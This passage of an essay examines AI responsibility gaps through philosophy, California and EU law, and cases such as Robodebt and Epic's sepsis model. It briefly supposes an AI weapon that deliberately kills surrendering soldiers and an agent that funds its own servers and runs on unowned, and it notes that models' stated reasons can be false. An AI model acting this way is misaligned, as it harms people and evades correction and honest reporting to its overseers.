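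Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem by letting a court arrest a ship when its owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If the owners don't appear, the court can sell the ship to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could seize an ownerless agent's funds or software in the same way.

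This could help the victims, but arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable. Software that anyone can copy may be worth nothing to a creditor, so the agent would need money of its own. Arresting a ship also doesn't involve blaming it. This would probably not trouble Leibo and colleagues, since they think there is no fact about who is a person beyond what communities decide. Someone who thinks blame can be deserved or undeserved will see their proposal as a way to pay for harm when nobody deserves the blame. The loan case doesn't require the proposal even for that purpose, because the bank and the vendor both exist and can pay.

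### The argument that no one is to blame

If the machine can't be responsible, there may be harms for which nobody is. The usual argument for such a responsibility gap has four premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Some machines cause harm that nobody could have controlled or foreseen.
3. The machines themselves can't be responsible.
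4. Someone ought to be responsible for such harm.

The last premise is easy to overlook. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but this isn't a responsibility gap, because nobody thinks anyone should be.

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), introduced the problem by arguing for the second premise. Normally, whether the maker or the user is responsible depends on how the product is supposed to behave. If someone burns a house down while using a candle properly, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Machines that learn after they leave the factory don't fit this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own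 settings since the sale, so nobody could have predicted this.

Matthias describes how programmers gradually lost control of their products. Someone who writes every line of a program can find and fix any error. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers that nobody can read directly. A system that learns by trial and error while in use must make mistakes to improve, so its creator has to allow them. Its behaviour also comes to depend on surroundings the creator never sees.

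Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap doesn't require the machine to reason. One of his central cases is a lift, which nobody supposes can think. He writes in a note that whether AI is really intelligent is "not relevant to the question at hand", because the gap concerns the humans' side of the relationship. If so, evidence for or against reasoning in language models can't close the gap.

The argument's weakness is that "foresee" can mean two things. Nobody can foresee when the lift will strand someone, but the manufacturer can foresee that it sometimes will. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it is no guarantee against a particular error. But we often blame people for risks they knew about. A driver with worn brakes can't tell which journey will end in a crash and is still to blame when one does. If foreseeing the risk is enough for blame, many of Matthias's cases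 are not responsibility gaps. The remaining gaps are harms from risks that nobody could reasonably have known about, or that it was reasonable to take. Matthias partly concedes that foreseeing the risk can be enough when he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

The loan model is also more predictable than the lift in one respect, because its parameters stay fixed while the bank uses it. The bank can therefore test the same version that it will use to assess applicants.

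### A weapon that chooses

Sparrow doesn't think unpredictability is enough to create a responsibility gap. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells will miss and is responsible if they kill the wrong people. If an autonomous weapon is only unpredictable, its commander is in much the same position.

For Sparrow, the problem arises if the weapon really chooses its targets. In his scenario, an aircraft run by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, for instance because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Blaming the officer would mean punishing someone for a choice they didn't make, and the machine itself can't be punished. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because in a just war someone must be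 able to answer for each death.

Reasoning matters more in Sparrow's argument than in Matthias's, because Sparrow's autonomous machine acts for reasons that come from its own goals and experience. The better a machine fits that description, the weaker the case for blaming the humans, but the machine may still be no fitter for blame than a child soldier. Evidence of reasoning could therefore widen the responsibility gap, but only if it showed that the machine reasons in pursuit of its own goals, and the loan model's task comes from the bank.

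Sparrow's argument also wrongly assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. A shopkeeper who hires a burglar to rob a rival is still to blame, even though the burglar freely chooses to do it. Likewise, we can condemn a commander for knowingly sending out a weapon that nobody can control.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that writers on the subject have run several problems together.

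| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to others | A doctor who can't give a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | An agency whose private contractor won't disclose how its software works |
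| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | A manager who looks only at a product's technical benefits |

Matthias and Sparrow describe only the first of these gaps. The second can exist when nothing has gone wrong. A loan officer who can't say what "unstable income" refers to has failed to explain the decision, even if the refusal was correct. The gaps also have different causes, many of which have nothing to do with learning machines. Large organisations have long made decisions through so many people that no individual seems to be at fault, and companies keep their software secret for commercial reasons.

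Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think culpability gaps matter because people who can't be blamed have less reason to be careful and victims are less likely to receive compensation. They criticise both Matthias, for treating the problem as insoluble, and those who dismiss it, such as Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Simpson and Müller compare AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse although everyone involved took reasonable care. Society accepts this if the risk is as low as engineers can make it and is shared fairly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, so Simpson and Müller are assuming an answer to the hardest part of the question. They propose designing both the technology and the organisation around it so that both respond to the relevant human reasons and suit people's actual abilities, which they call meaningful human control.

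### A gap that needs no machine

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe a responsibility gap that involves only people. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If neither does and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither the board nor the governor could have guaranteed clemency alone. Jiang and Naumov count people as responsible only if they could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did, so by their definition nobody is responsible for the execution.

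A bank could create the same gap by granting loans only when the model and the officer both approve. If both refuse, neither approval alone would have secured the loan. Giving the officer the final say removes the gap, because the officer could then have granted the loan whatever the model recommended.

But the definition is questionable. Suppose two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. Neither could have saved the victim by not shooting, so on this definition neither is responsible, though almost everyone would say that both are. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge another sense in which people are responsible if their own action was enough to guarantee the outcome. In that sense, the board and the governor are both responsible. Whether a gap exists can therefore depend on the definition alone.

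### Too many people to answer

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), uses the assassins to argue that AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't at fault, but it would be appalling to treat the death as nothing to do with the driver. Kiener thinks the parents can demand an answer, even if the only honest one is that the driver took every care and still hit the child.

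Kiener draws from this the general rule that people are answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener supports the rule with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on doesn't disappear. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, and couldn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Likewise, a driver who was supposed to prevent accidents and didn't should do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family.

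In another example, an engineer called Carol writes software that speeds up a car when the road looks clear, and its owner, Dan, fits tyres with less grip. One foggy day the two choices cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and so are testers, regulators and anyone else who contributed and had a relevant duty. In practice, nobody can question all of them, and picking out a few seems arbitrary. One of Kiener's solutions is for a suitable person to volunteer to answer for the crash.

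Answering for a decision isn't the same as deserving blame for it, so a culpability gap could remain. Kiener replies that if everyone involved has to account for their part, anyone who still sees a gap needs to explain what further purpose blame would serve. Kiener still allows for blame where an inquiry finds someone at fault. The reply is persuasive for accidents, where the family mostly needs the truth, but less so for Sparrow's war crime, where explanations from a dozen blameless people would probably not satisfy the relatives.

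Others dispute the fourth premise, that someone ought to be responsible. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* argues, in Danaher's summary, that there is no gap whether or not we can trace the harm back to a person. If we can, that person is responsible, and if we can't, it makes no sense to demand that someone be responsible. This may be too quick, because a victim can reasonably object to a company building a system in such a way that nobody would be responsible for it.

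Königs (2022) is also doubtful, arguing in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that it is unclear when such gaps occur, and that those who worry about them haven't shown why one would be so bad.

Danaher goes further and welcomes some gaps. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator will fail someone whatever happens. Blaming the doctor is unfair, and the guilt may be hard to bear. A reliable machine could make the choice without suffering, but this helps nobody if we then look for a person to blame. Danaher grants that companies could abuse the idea by using machines to disguise their own decisions. The argument covers only tragic choices, in which every option breaks a real obligation. The refused loan isn't one of these, because the applicant could have repaid it and approving it would have wronged nobody.

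### Testing the two inferences

If an AI model doesn't reason, that may rule out blaming the model, but it doesn't show that anyone else is to blame. A lift doesn't reason, and whether its manufacturer is to blame for a breakdown still depends on what the manufacturer controlled and could have known. Anyone who argues that humans are responsible because AI doesn't reason must also identify a particular person who had enough control and could have foreseen the risk.

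The opposite inference, that AI reasons and therefore shares the blame, leaves out many more conditions. The model would also need to understand moral reasons, last long enough to be held to account, answer for its decision, make amends and bear a penalty. Current language models don't meet most of these conditions, however well they reason.

Even if a machine did meet all the conditions for blame, the people involved would not automatically be cleared. Kiener borrows a distinction from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman between being fully responsible and being solely responsible. Several parties can each be fully responsible for the same outcome, just as two assassins can each deserve full blame for the same murder.

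### The officer, the bank and the vendor

How much blame the officer deserves depends on facts that the signature on the file doesn't show. Suppose the officer had the applicant's bank statements, 20 minutes to read them and the authority to overrule the model, but approved the refusal without looking. That officer had control and could have discovered the mistake, and so deserves some blame. An officer who handles a hundred files a day, sees only the recommendation and the words "unstable income", and needs a manager's permission to disagree has little control and no realistic way of discovering the mistake. Sparrow raises the same doubt about blaming fighter pilots who have only seconds to act when a computer identifies aircraft as hostile.

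Whether the model reasons could affect the officer's blame indirectly, because we judge the officer's conduct in light of what the officer knew about the model. Relying on the model would have been more sensible if tests had shown that it responds well to good reasons in unusual files. But if the officer knew that its stated reasons were often false, relying on them would have been careless.

The bank chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided how many files each officer would handle. It couldn't have predicted this particular refusal, but it could have predicted that a model tested mostly on salaried people would sometimes misjudge other applicants. If it never checked for this, it exposed those applicants to a foreseeable risk. Unlike the model, the bank will still exist next year, and it can explain its policy, pay the applicant and change how it works. Those who doubt that an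 organisation can deserve blame can make the same complaint against the managers who made these choices.

If the vendor counted the people with irregular work in its training data and clearly warned the bank, much of the responsibility passed to the bank when it used the model anyway. Sparrow makes the same argument about weapons whose makers disclose their limits. If a manager at the vendor knew about the problem and kept quiet, that manager deserves the most blame. If nobody at the vendor counted, the vendor's blame depends on whether a competent developer would have.

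All three may also have been careful. Suppose the vendor gave a warning, the bank tested the model on the few suitable loans it had, and the officer read the file but made a reasonable mistake about an unusual pattern of payments. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame, as when a bridge falls despite good engineering. On Kiener's account, the applicant could still demand an explanation from each of them, and the next best thing to a correct decision would be for the bank to reopen the file and grant the loan.

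## Do laws and courts ask whether the system reasons?

The bank might owe the refused applicant compensation even if nobody deserves blame, because some laws make people pay for harm without moral fault. Courts also can't wait for researchers to agree on whether AI reasons. In the leading cases and statutes on AI-assisted decisions, liability depends on who used the system, for what purpose, how heavily people relied on it, and what they did to check it, not on whether the system reasons.

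The closest thing to a legal test of reasoning is the word "infer". California's Civil Code and the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on the sale and use of AI systems, both define AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The AI Act's preamble adds that the capacity to infer enables "learning, reasoning or modelling". But the definition only determines which systems the law covers. A credit scorer that learned a statistical pattern from past loans would very probably meet it, even though the scorer doesn't take any premise to support a conclusion, which Boghossian requires of an inference.

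### Fault and strict liability

Under a fault rule, people pay for harm only if they fell short of a required standard, usually by being careless. California's general rule is a fault rule. *AB 316* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis of an AI bill, summarises it as responsibility for injuries caused by a "want of ordinary care or skill". The victim normally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused the loss by breaching it.

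Under strict liability, being careful is no defence. If a defective kettle burns someone, its maker pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The victim still has to prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn.

A business can also be liable for someone else's fault. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while at work, the employer usually has to pay, even if it trained the driver well.

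### An airline and its chatbot

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that a passenger could buy a ticket first and claim the reduction afterwards. Another page on the site gave the correct rule, and the airline refused to pay.

Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, quotes the tribunal's decision. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from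 a static page or a chatbot. The argument would have been weak even if a person had given the advice, since companies are commonly held responsible for what their staff tell customers.

The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and is harmed by. Liability of this kind depends on fault. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot, not me* reports that the tribunal found Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that visitors could not reasonably be expected to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

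The airline apparently gave no evidence about what kind of chatbot it used. The tribunal could decide the case without knowing whether the program was a language model or only looked up stored replies. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply equally well to a much more capable system.

### A screening tool that rejects job applicants

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his 40s, sued the company, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer, so Mobley needed another legal basis for holding it responsible for the rejections.

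According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the federal court in California held that Workday was not an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court held that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. The agent here is the company, not its software, so the ruling doesn't support the idea that a program can be responsible.

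In the July 2024 order that let the case proceed, Judge Rita Lin saw no reason to treat delegation to software differently from delegation to a person. She did distinguish Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, from software that rigidly applies criteria set by the employer. Nothing in *Moffatt* comes as close to examining how a system works. Still, a tool takes part in hiring whether it rejects people through crude association or after carefully weighing their experience.

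State of mind would matter more in a claim of intentional discrimination. Dorrian reports in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* that Lin dismissed those claims and mostly let the case continue on the theory of disparate impact. Under that theory, a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended it to.

The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate. In May 2025 it conditionally allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of a group that may include millions of applicants, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). The law firm Duane Morris stresses that this was a ruling on a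 motion to dismiss, not a final decision on the merits.

### The defence that California removed

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from claiming as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule comes from a bill called AB 316 and is now California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, presents the law as a simple guardrail that will hold up as the technology develops.

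That is plausible, because the rule applies however sophisticated the AI is. The legislature could keep people and companies answerable for AI without deciding that it can't reason. But the law doesn't by itself make anyone liable. The victim still has to establish fault or some other ground for liability, and the defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

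Matthias's lift stranded an executive after changing its own settings. In California, its manufacturer could no longer defend itself by arguing that the lift had acted autonomously, but it could still argue that no careful manufacturer would have foreseen such a change. The two arguments are similar, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them.

### A credit score that counts as a decision

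The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of credit. A company might hope to avoid the rule by having a person sign a decision based on a machine's score.

The Court of Justice of the EU limited that strategy in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that compares people with others who share their characteristics to predict whether they will repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

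The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally wouldn't have the information.

The agency therefore has to answer for the score under data protection law. It may produce such scores only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. The court treated the score as a decision because of how lenders used it, and didn't ask whether SCHUFA's openly statistical method amounted to judgement or reasoning.

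### What a company has to explain

In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit firm told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it provided suggested that CK's credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

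The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the system does not remove the duty to explain. The court suggested that saying how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

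Trade secrets don't remove the duty. A company that wants to protect them must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access when access would reveal a trade secret, and the court found that rule incompatible with EU law.

The words "actually applied" matter for language models because their written reasoning doesn't always describe how they reached a result. It can look like an ideal explanation because it is short and in plain language, but a false account would not meet the court's standard. The court's other suggestion is easier to follow, because a company can edit the file and rerun the model without knowing whether the model reasons.

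### Duties that depend on the intended purpose

The AI Act sets many of its duties according to what a system is for. It classes some uses as high-risk, including hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness. A narrow credit scorer and a general language model fall under the same rules if the provider, normally the company that develops and sells the system, intends them for assessing credit. If a bank buys a general assistant and turns it into a credit assessor, the bank takes on the provider's duties.

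Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for deployers. They must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months if they control those logs. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also tell people when such a system makes or supports decisions about them.

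The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A loan officer who reviews a hundred files a day and needs a manager's permission to disagree with the model would probably not qualify. Even well-supported reviewers may miss errors.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which it identifies partly by their "significant generality" and ability to do a wide range of tasks competently. Developers must document these models and give information to companies that build on them. Extra duties apply to models with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These rules are based on generality and computing power, and the Act has no test for reasoning.

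In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules. It explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025, with EU enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 |
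| High-risk uses such as credit assessment and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that enforcement for general-purpose models started on schedule, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the later date for older models. The postponement also has a lasting effect, because high-risk systems already in use when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems, however, must comply by August 2030.

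The Act also lets a person ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Unlike the GDPR right, this right doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. But it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects this to limit its practical effect. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), wants explanations good enough for people to challenge a decision effectively.

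*Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the right's starting date as 2 August 2026. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right may not cover any systems before then.

### Compensation for defective software

Fines under the AI Act don't compensate the person harmed. People can seek compensation for injuries and damage under the EU's Product Liability Directive, which imposes strict liability on manufacturers. The revised version, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly includes software, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have to write it into their own laws by that date.

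A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. A court considers, among other things, how the manufacturer presented the product and whether the product can keep learning after it is sold. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This directly addresses the kind of gap Matthias described, at least where someone is injured, because the victim doesn't have to show that anyone could have foreseen the particular failure.

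Manufacturers have a defence if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless a country has excluded that defence. Better tools for examining models could therefore make it harder to use. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims who had to prove fault. Under certain conditions, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it that October. Claims based on fault therefore still depend mostly on each country's own law.

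### How a model's workings become evidence

Courts needn't decide whether a model reasons, but they may have to decide narrower questions about how it works, such as what a defendant could have foreseen. For the vendor, that depends on what it knew about the gaps in its training data. By 2026, researchers had published many tests showing that a model's stated reasons can be false, so a company could hardly say that year that this was unforeseeable.

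The same facts affect the standard of care. A careful bank would test the model for both random and consistent errors, and evidence that the model passed could help the bank show that relying on it was sensible.

Strict liability depends on whether the product was defective. One wrong answer doesn't prove a defect, but a repeated failure in ordinary use might. Advertising could matter too. If a company sells a medical model as one that reasons like a doctor, patients may be entitled to expect more safety from it than from a search tool, whether or not the description is accurate.

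All of this depends on proof. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and Ana Jankov, published by the privacy association IAPP on 25 November 2026, argues that EU law is getting better at identifying who has a legal duty, but that it is harder to reconstruct how a decision came about. The organisation that owes the explanation often lacks the technical evidence for it, because different companies may control the model, the data, the surrounding software and the business rules.

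Ordinary record-keeping adds to the problem because companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that shaped the result. Suppliers also update or replace the models they host. Without a record of these changes, Piernot warns, it can be impossible to tell which configuration produced a disputed outcome. The bank could then not repeat the decision to test the model's stated reason.

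The revised Product Liability Directive deals with part of this difficulty. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The claimant can then win without anyone finding out exactly how the model reached its output.

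### The refused loan in the EU

Suppose the bank is in the EU and the applicant wants an ordinary consumer loan. If the officer almost always follows the model, the reasoning in the SCHUFA case suggests that the recommendation itself counts as an automated decision, even though the officer signs the final one. The bank would need one of the GDPR's exceptions to use the model this way, and would normally have to let the applicant give their side, contest the refusal and have a person review it.

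The bank would also have to explain what happened. Giving "unstable income" as the reason probably isn't enough, because the applicant still wouldn't know which data the model used. The bank might be able to say that the model would have recommended approval if the same yearly income had arrived in twelve equal payments. It should say so only if it has tested this on the version of the model that assessed the applicant, which requires the records whose absence worries Piernot.

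If the officer read the file and made a real decision, the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions would probably not apply. The applicant could turn to the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which lets consumers ask for an explanation and a human review when a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person took part. National laws implementing the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

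The AI Act gives the applicant less help for now. The National Law Review confirms that the rules for credit assessment were among those delayed until December 2027. Even then, this model would be exempt if the bank had kept it without significant design changes. Replacing it with a newer model would probably end the exemption.

The applicant may find it harder to get compensation than an explanation. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover the refusal, since nobody was injured and no property was damaged. The applicant could claim compensation under the GDPR if the bank violated the regulation and the violation caused a loss, such as the extra interest on a more expensive loan elsewhere. Any other claim would depend on national law, and often on proving that the bank or the vendor was careless.

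### The refused loan in California

In California, neither the bank nor the vendor could defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously, because the state bars both users and developers from using that defense. The bank could still argue that the mistake was unforeseeable or that the vendor was partly at fault for hiding the gap in the model's training data.

But the applicant's claim may fail before the ban matters. California courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the state's Supreme Court refused to impose a duty of care on a lender handling a borrower's request to change a loan. An applicant who was carelessly refused a new loan would probably face the same obstacle. Strict product liability in California doesn't normally cover such losses either.

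*Mobley* would be of limited use, because it concerns employment, and the law doesn't generally protect seasonal workers as a group. If tests showed the model used addresses as a substitute for race, the applicant could have a discrimination claim, though some of the relevant laws require proof of intent.

The applicant's best argument may concern the bank's explanation. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit, and the official commentary on its rules requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A sample notice in the rules lists "temporary or irregular employment" as a possible reason, so "unstable income" might be specific enough. But if the address led to the refusal, the bank would have given a false reason, and the applicant could challenge it on that ground without having to prove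 whether the model reasoned.

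## Who answered for it when automated decisions went wrong?

The refused loan is an invented example. In four real cases, an automated system got something wrong and people had to work out who should answer for it. The systems range from a calculation a clerk could do by hand to AI agents that broke into another company. In every case it was clear which organisations had built or used the system, but it was harder to get them to look for the fault, admit it and put it right.

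### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits the government thought it had overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, traced it to a proposal by the Department of Human Services. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but tax records usually gave only a total for a longer period, often a year. The scheme spread that total evenly over the fortnights and claimed the person owed a debt if the result was higher than the income they had reported.

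Averaging a year's income across fortnights works only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Suppose someone is out of work for half the year and claims $500 a fortnight, then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. They earn $26,000 that year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. A simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 would reduce the benefit to $50 for someone earning $1,000. The calculation produces a debt of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or $5,850 in total, although the person owes nothing.

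The mistake affected people with irregular work, like the applicant in the loan example. The calculation worked as designed, so gaps in training data can't explain the mistake. Staff had once checked mismatches by hand and could ask employers for payslips. Robodebt removed most of that work, and people had to disprove their own debts, sometimes years later.

The Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports. The Robodebt royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

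Officials had plenty of warning. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, says the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Peter Whiteford, a policy specialist who later analysed the data for the inquiry, told ANU Reporter that he had warned about averaging in 2017. According to Community Legal Centres Australia, a tribunal that hears benefit appeals also rejected the method in many cases. The government carried on for almost three years after the first wave of criticism. In the preface to the inquiry's report, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" and remarked on how little interest officials had shown in whether the scheme was legal.

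In November 2019, the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was invalid. A class action settlement in 2020 included $112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025, after the inquiry had produced new evidence of what officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further $475 million. All of this was public money, so the people who designed and defended the scheme did not pay for it.

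Holding individuals to account took longer. The inquiry referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which declined to investigate in June 2024 because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence (The New Daily, 2024). It later changed its mind, and in 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. No prosecution followed. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* quotes the commission's explanation that there was too little admissible evidence to prove the alleged offences, partly because a criminal court could not hear key admissions made during the investigation.

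The commission cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that official advice was misleading. Morrison welcomed this and said ministers must be able to rely on such advice. The Greens, an opposition party, complained to The Point that the scheme's political and bureaucratic "architects" had "walked away scot-free".

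Nobody defended Robodebt by saying the calculation was intelligent or had made its own decision, but people still passed responsibility to one another. Morrison's argument has the same form as that of a loan officer who says it was reasonable to trust the model's recommendation. Whether either excuse holds depends on what the person could have checked and what should have made them suspicious. Being cleared of corruption doesn't settle this, because someone can be careless without being corrupt.

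### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, built a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from their records. Unlike Robodebt, whose designers wrote its rule themselves, the model learned its pattern from past patients, but it was still a narrow system that only scored sepsis risk.

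*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The study measured how well the model's scores separated patients with sepsis from those without, using the area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the figure was 0.63 at Michigan.

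A hospital also has to choose the score that triggers an alert to staff. At the threshold Wong and colleagues used, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and raised no alert in 83% of the stays without it. For every 1,000 stays, that works out roughly as follows.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 |

The model missed two-thirds of the cases, and staff would have had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the cases it caught. Of 2,552 stays with sepsis, it flagged only 183 in which the patient had not received antibiotics promptly, which are the cases an early warning is meant to catch.

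Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, which hospitals record to get paid. Singh considers these too imprecise to show when sepsis began. A model can predict which patients will have a sepsis code on their bill and still be poor at identifying who is about to become ill. Differences in data between hospitals may also have contributed to the gap between Epic's figure and the researchers'.

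The harm is harder to establish than in Robodebt. Wong and colleagues compared predictions with outcomes and did not try to show that a particular patient died because of a missing alert. A patient whose sepsis the model missed would probably never learn that it had given them a low score. Doctors could also rely on their own judgement, so a missed alert did not necessarily mean a missed diagnosis.

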